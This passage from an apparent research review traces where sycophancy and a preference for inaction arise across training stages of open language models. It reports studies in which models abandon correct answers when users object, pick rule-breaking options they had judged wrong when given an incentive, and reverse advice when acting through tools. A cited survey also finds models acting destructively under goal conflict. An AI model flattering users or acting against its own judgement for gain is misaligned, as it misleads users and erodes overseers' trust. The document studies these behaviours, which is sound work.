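In all nine combinations of model and test, the instruction-tuned checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the same model after preference tuning. The largest later increase came from OLMo 3's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) stage, which raised the model's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points, even though a program can't verify opinions.

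In ELEPHANT, all three models avoided direct guidance and validated the user's feelings much more often after instruction tuning. The example replies they were trained on may well have done the same.

DPO raised OLMo 3's score by only 3 points on SycEval, compared with 19 in the test by Blank and colleagues. Much of the difference may be because SycEval's objections can suggest an answer, as in "I think it's...", and OLMo 3 already gives in to nearly all objections of that kind before DPO.

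### Two ways of agreeing

A user can influence a model by stating a view with the question or by objecting to its answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 13 checkpoints from five lines of models and found that they have different origins.

For views stated with the question, they compared the model's lead for its own answer $\hat a$ over the user's answer $x$ with and without the user's statement:

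$$\text{push} = \ln\frac{p(\hat a)}{p(x)} - \ln\frac{p(\hat a \mid \text{statement})}{p(x \mid \text{statement})}.$$

A model changes its answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose "I think the answer is B" has a push of 2 on both a base model and a tuned model. The base model, with a lead of 1 (odds of about 3 to 1), will switch to B, while the tuned model, with a lead of 3 (about 20 to 1), will keep its answer. Tuning makes models much more confident, so a tuned model can change its answer less often even if it gives the user's view just as much weight.

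Other people's claims already influenced every base model, as measured by push, and a professor's claims had more influence than those of a stranger who is usually wrong. Tuning often increased the push but rarely reversed the main comparisons.

The result was different when the user objected after the answer. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, and every tuned checkpoint abandoned its answer more often than its base model did at the same level of confidence. In Tülu 3, the instruction-tuned checkpoint gave in most often and DPO reduced the rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose at each stage. Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed about the origin of sycophancy because some measured deference to a stated view and others measured giving in to an objection.

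### From early pretraining to the finished model

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides the longest record, covering 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, 504 of them from pretraining. It used 240 moral scenarios, including one in which someone bakes peanut cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user then stated the opposite opinion, simply challenged the verdict or said something neutral, and the model gave a second verdict.

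The neutral remark matters because an unstable model changes its mind for no reason. At the end of its main pretraining phase, OLMo 3 7B abandoned 46% of the verdicts after a neutral remark. Without this control, such a model would look highly sycophantic, which makes the base models' high SycEval scores hard to interpret. Huang and Cai therefore subtracted the neutral rate:

$$S = P(\text{change after opposing opinion}) - P(\text{change after neutral remark}).$$

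OLMo 3's score was 0.24 at the end of the main phase of pretraining. It rose to 0.59 in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late phase of pretraining in which Ai2 added instruction data, and was 0.54 in the finished base model. Tuning for conversation then lowered the score and tuning for reasoning raised it, each by about 0.15 or less. Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, scored 0.10 as a base model, 0.27 after instruction tuning and 0.30 at the end of training. So OLMo 3's base model had learned much of this behaviour before tuning began, but probably from the kind of text that developers normally use for tuning.

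Huang and Cai repeated the test with factual claims. The base models differed widely, and tuning raised the score by different amounts.

| Base model | Score before tuning | Scores of tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39 | Instruct 0.50, Think 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | Tülu 3 0.12, Meta's Instruct 0.22, Hermes 3 0.25 |

Most of the behaviour seems to come from pretraining in OLMo 3 but from tuning in Llama 3.1, so conclusions drawn from one model may not hold for the other. The effect of a single recipe also depends on the subject, since OLMo 3's conversational tuning raised the score on factual claims and lowered it on moral scenarios.

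An average score can also obscure which questions a model changes its answer on when someone disagrees. In the peanut case, an opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes 3 would change its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised the chance for Meta's model only from 49% to 60%. Each model's pattern formed mainly during its own tuning. For Tülu 3 8B, using the DPO checkpoint to predict the final model's pattern removed 85% of the remaining error, whereas using another chatbot built on the same base removed 19%.

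### Judging an action and taking it

The evidence so far is about what models say, but Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether they act on their own moral judgements, using 248 scenarios like the one about the hospital bonus for shorter waiting times. The model judged each scenario as an onlooker and chose what to do as the person involved, both with and without the incentive.

OLMo 3 took an option it had judged wrong in 19% of the scenarios that passed a screen, compared with 10% when nothing was at stake and 58% when the system prompt ordered it to break the rule. The screen kept mainly scenarios in which the model broke the rule only some of the time, so 19% is not its general rate of misconduct. The model also reasoned before judging but had to act immediately, which could explain part of the gap between its judgments and its actions.

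To isolate the effect of the incentive, Reblitz-Richardson compared the probabilities of the rule-breaking option:

$$E = (p_{\text{act}} - p_{\text{judge}}) - (p_{\text{act}}^{0} - p_{\text{judge}}^{0}),$$

where the zeros mark the version without an incentive. In the screened scenarios, OLMo 3 gave the rule-breaking option 44% when acting and 26% when judging. Without the incentive, the figures were 28% and 16%. The incentive therefore widened the gap by about 5 points. The table gives the same measure on a wider set of 586 scenarios that were not screened on any model's behaviour. Every model read them in its own chat template, since removing the template can reverse the result.

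| Model | Effect of the incentive | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 1.8 points | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's Instruct | 2.8 points | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 | 0.1 points | −0.7 to 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | −0.8 points | −2.3 to 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.1 points | −1.1 to 0.8 |

The two Llama rows are the most informative because Meta and Ai2 started from the same pretrained weights. Meta's model acted against its own judgement more when it had something to gain, while Ai2's Tülu 3 showed no detectable effect. The training recipe must account for the difference, as it did for the different amounts of hedging that four recipes produced on this base model.

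The stages after instruction tuning changed the effect little. In OLMo 3 it was already 1.5 points after instruction tuning, DPO didn't increase it, and RLVR added about 0.4 points. Tülu 3 showed no effect at any stage. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the two Llama recipes diverge early, but the study tested only the finished version of Meta's model, where the effect could have appeared at any stage.

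DPO had one consistent effect. Even with no incentive, it moved OLMo 3 by 1.1 points and Tülu 3 by 1.7 points towards the rule-breaking option when the models were acting, relative to when they were judging. We would expect the opposite shift if preference tuning simply made models cautious.

### Does cautious advice become cautious action?

A chatbot's advice about whether to intervene may not match what it does when it controls the tools itself. In *When Agents Act* (2025), cited by Reblitz-Richardson, Strakhov and Anthropic's model Claude put dilemmas about AI ethics to nine chatbots, first as a question about what should be done and then as a situation in which the chatbot could act by calling a tool. The choice reversed in 47.6% of 351 pairs. In 48.5% of the reversals the chatbot intervened less when acting than it had recommended, and in 36.5% it intervened more.

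These figures suggest that models may be even more reluctant to intervene when they act than when they advise, but the evidence is weak. Each choice came from a single random answer, and a model that picks one of two options 70% of the time will give different answers in 42% of pairs of answers by chance. The percentages correspond to about 81 reversals towards less intervention and 61 towards more. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten.

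Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios measure rule-breaking rather than intervention, but an additional set of 264 comes closer to measuring inaction. In these, waiting for written approval lets an absent person suffer a loss, which the model can prevent only by openly breaking the approval rule. GPT-OSS-20B chose to prevent the loss in 54% of usable cases when it answered immediately and in 25% after reasoning. Much of the shift was towards contacting the approver, which would be too late to prevent the loss.

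Either a preference for inaction or obedience to rules could produce these choices. To tell which, researchers would need scenarios in which the rule requires the model to act. The result also shows that reasoning doesn't always make a model more likely to intervene, although thinking step by step lowered the omission bias rate of every main model on the OMIT benchmark.

Good judgement on a questionnaire does not reliably predict good behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act on their own, reports that some models score well on tests of moral judgement but still act destructively when their goals conflict or others pressure them. A developer who wants to know whether an agent is too passive therefore has to test it while it carries out tasks.

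### Saying "no" and still agreeing with the user

A model can both favour "no" and be sycophantic. A question like "Should I report my colleague?" doesn't state an opinion for the model to agree with, so the bias towards "no" can decide the answer. When the user does state an opinion, the model's tendency to agree with it can outweigh that bias.

Suppose the bias lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 1, a user's stated opinion moves them by 2 toward the answer the user favours, and the model has no other reason to prefer either answer.

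| What the user adds to the question | Log-odds of "yes" | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 27% |
| "I think I should." | +1 | 73% |
| "I don't think I should." | −3 | 5% |

This model usually says "no" to a neutral question and usually agrees with a user who has a view. To measure the two tendencies separately, a researcher has to test it with users who favour "yes" and users who favour "no". The model says "yes" 73% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. Half the difference, 34 points, measures the pull of the user's view. The average, 39%, is below 50% because of the bias towards "no".

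Huang and Cai use the half-difference because it cancels out any general preference for one verdict. The OLMo 3 base model scored 42 points on it. They didn't ask yes–no questions about whether to act, and the studies of inaction described earlier didn't vary the user's opinion, so it is unknown whether the user's opinion or the preference for inaction has more influence on real advice.

The combination would be worst for someone who already leans against acting, because both tendencies then favour "no". A firm "no" from such a model may therefore reflect the user's own reluctance. Someone who wants to act could get a "yes" just by saying so or by objecting to the first answer.

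### Is "RLHF" to blame?

RLHF in the strict sense relies on human choices. The increase in OLMo 3's agreement came from DPO, and no human chose between the replies in most of the preference pairs. The increase is therefore evidence about preference tuning on text from other models, and it doesn't show that people's preference for agreement caused the change.

Preference tuning can make a model give in more or less often, depending on the replies used. It lowered Tülu 3's rate to 7.0% with one set of replies and raised it to 27.0% with another. Instruction tuning contributed much of the sycophancy in some tests, and mid-training contributed much of it in OLMo 3. Identifying the stage doesn't establish what caused the change, because developers usually change the data, the training method and the amount of training all at once.

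Human approval could still be an indirect cause. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the instruction data came from leading commercial models, which had been through preference tuning. A habit that GPT-4o learned from raters could therefore appear in Tülu 3 at instruction tuning, before any preference training. Testing a model after each training stage shows when it acquired a habit, but not how the habit got into the training data.

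The same caution applies to the preference for inaction, because Study 4 by Cheung and colleagues suggests at most that Meta's recipe produces it. An inexpensive next step, at least for the 8-billion-parameter model, would be to put balanced dilemmas to Tülu 3's three published checkpoints and to Meta's version, all built on the same base. If only Meta's model preferred inaction, tuning a model into a chatbot would not be enough to produce the bias. If Tülu 3 also preferred inaction, the checkpoints would show whether the bias was there after instruction tuning or appeared only with DPO or RLVR.
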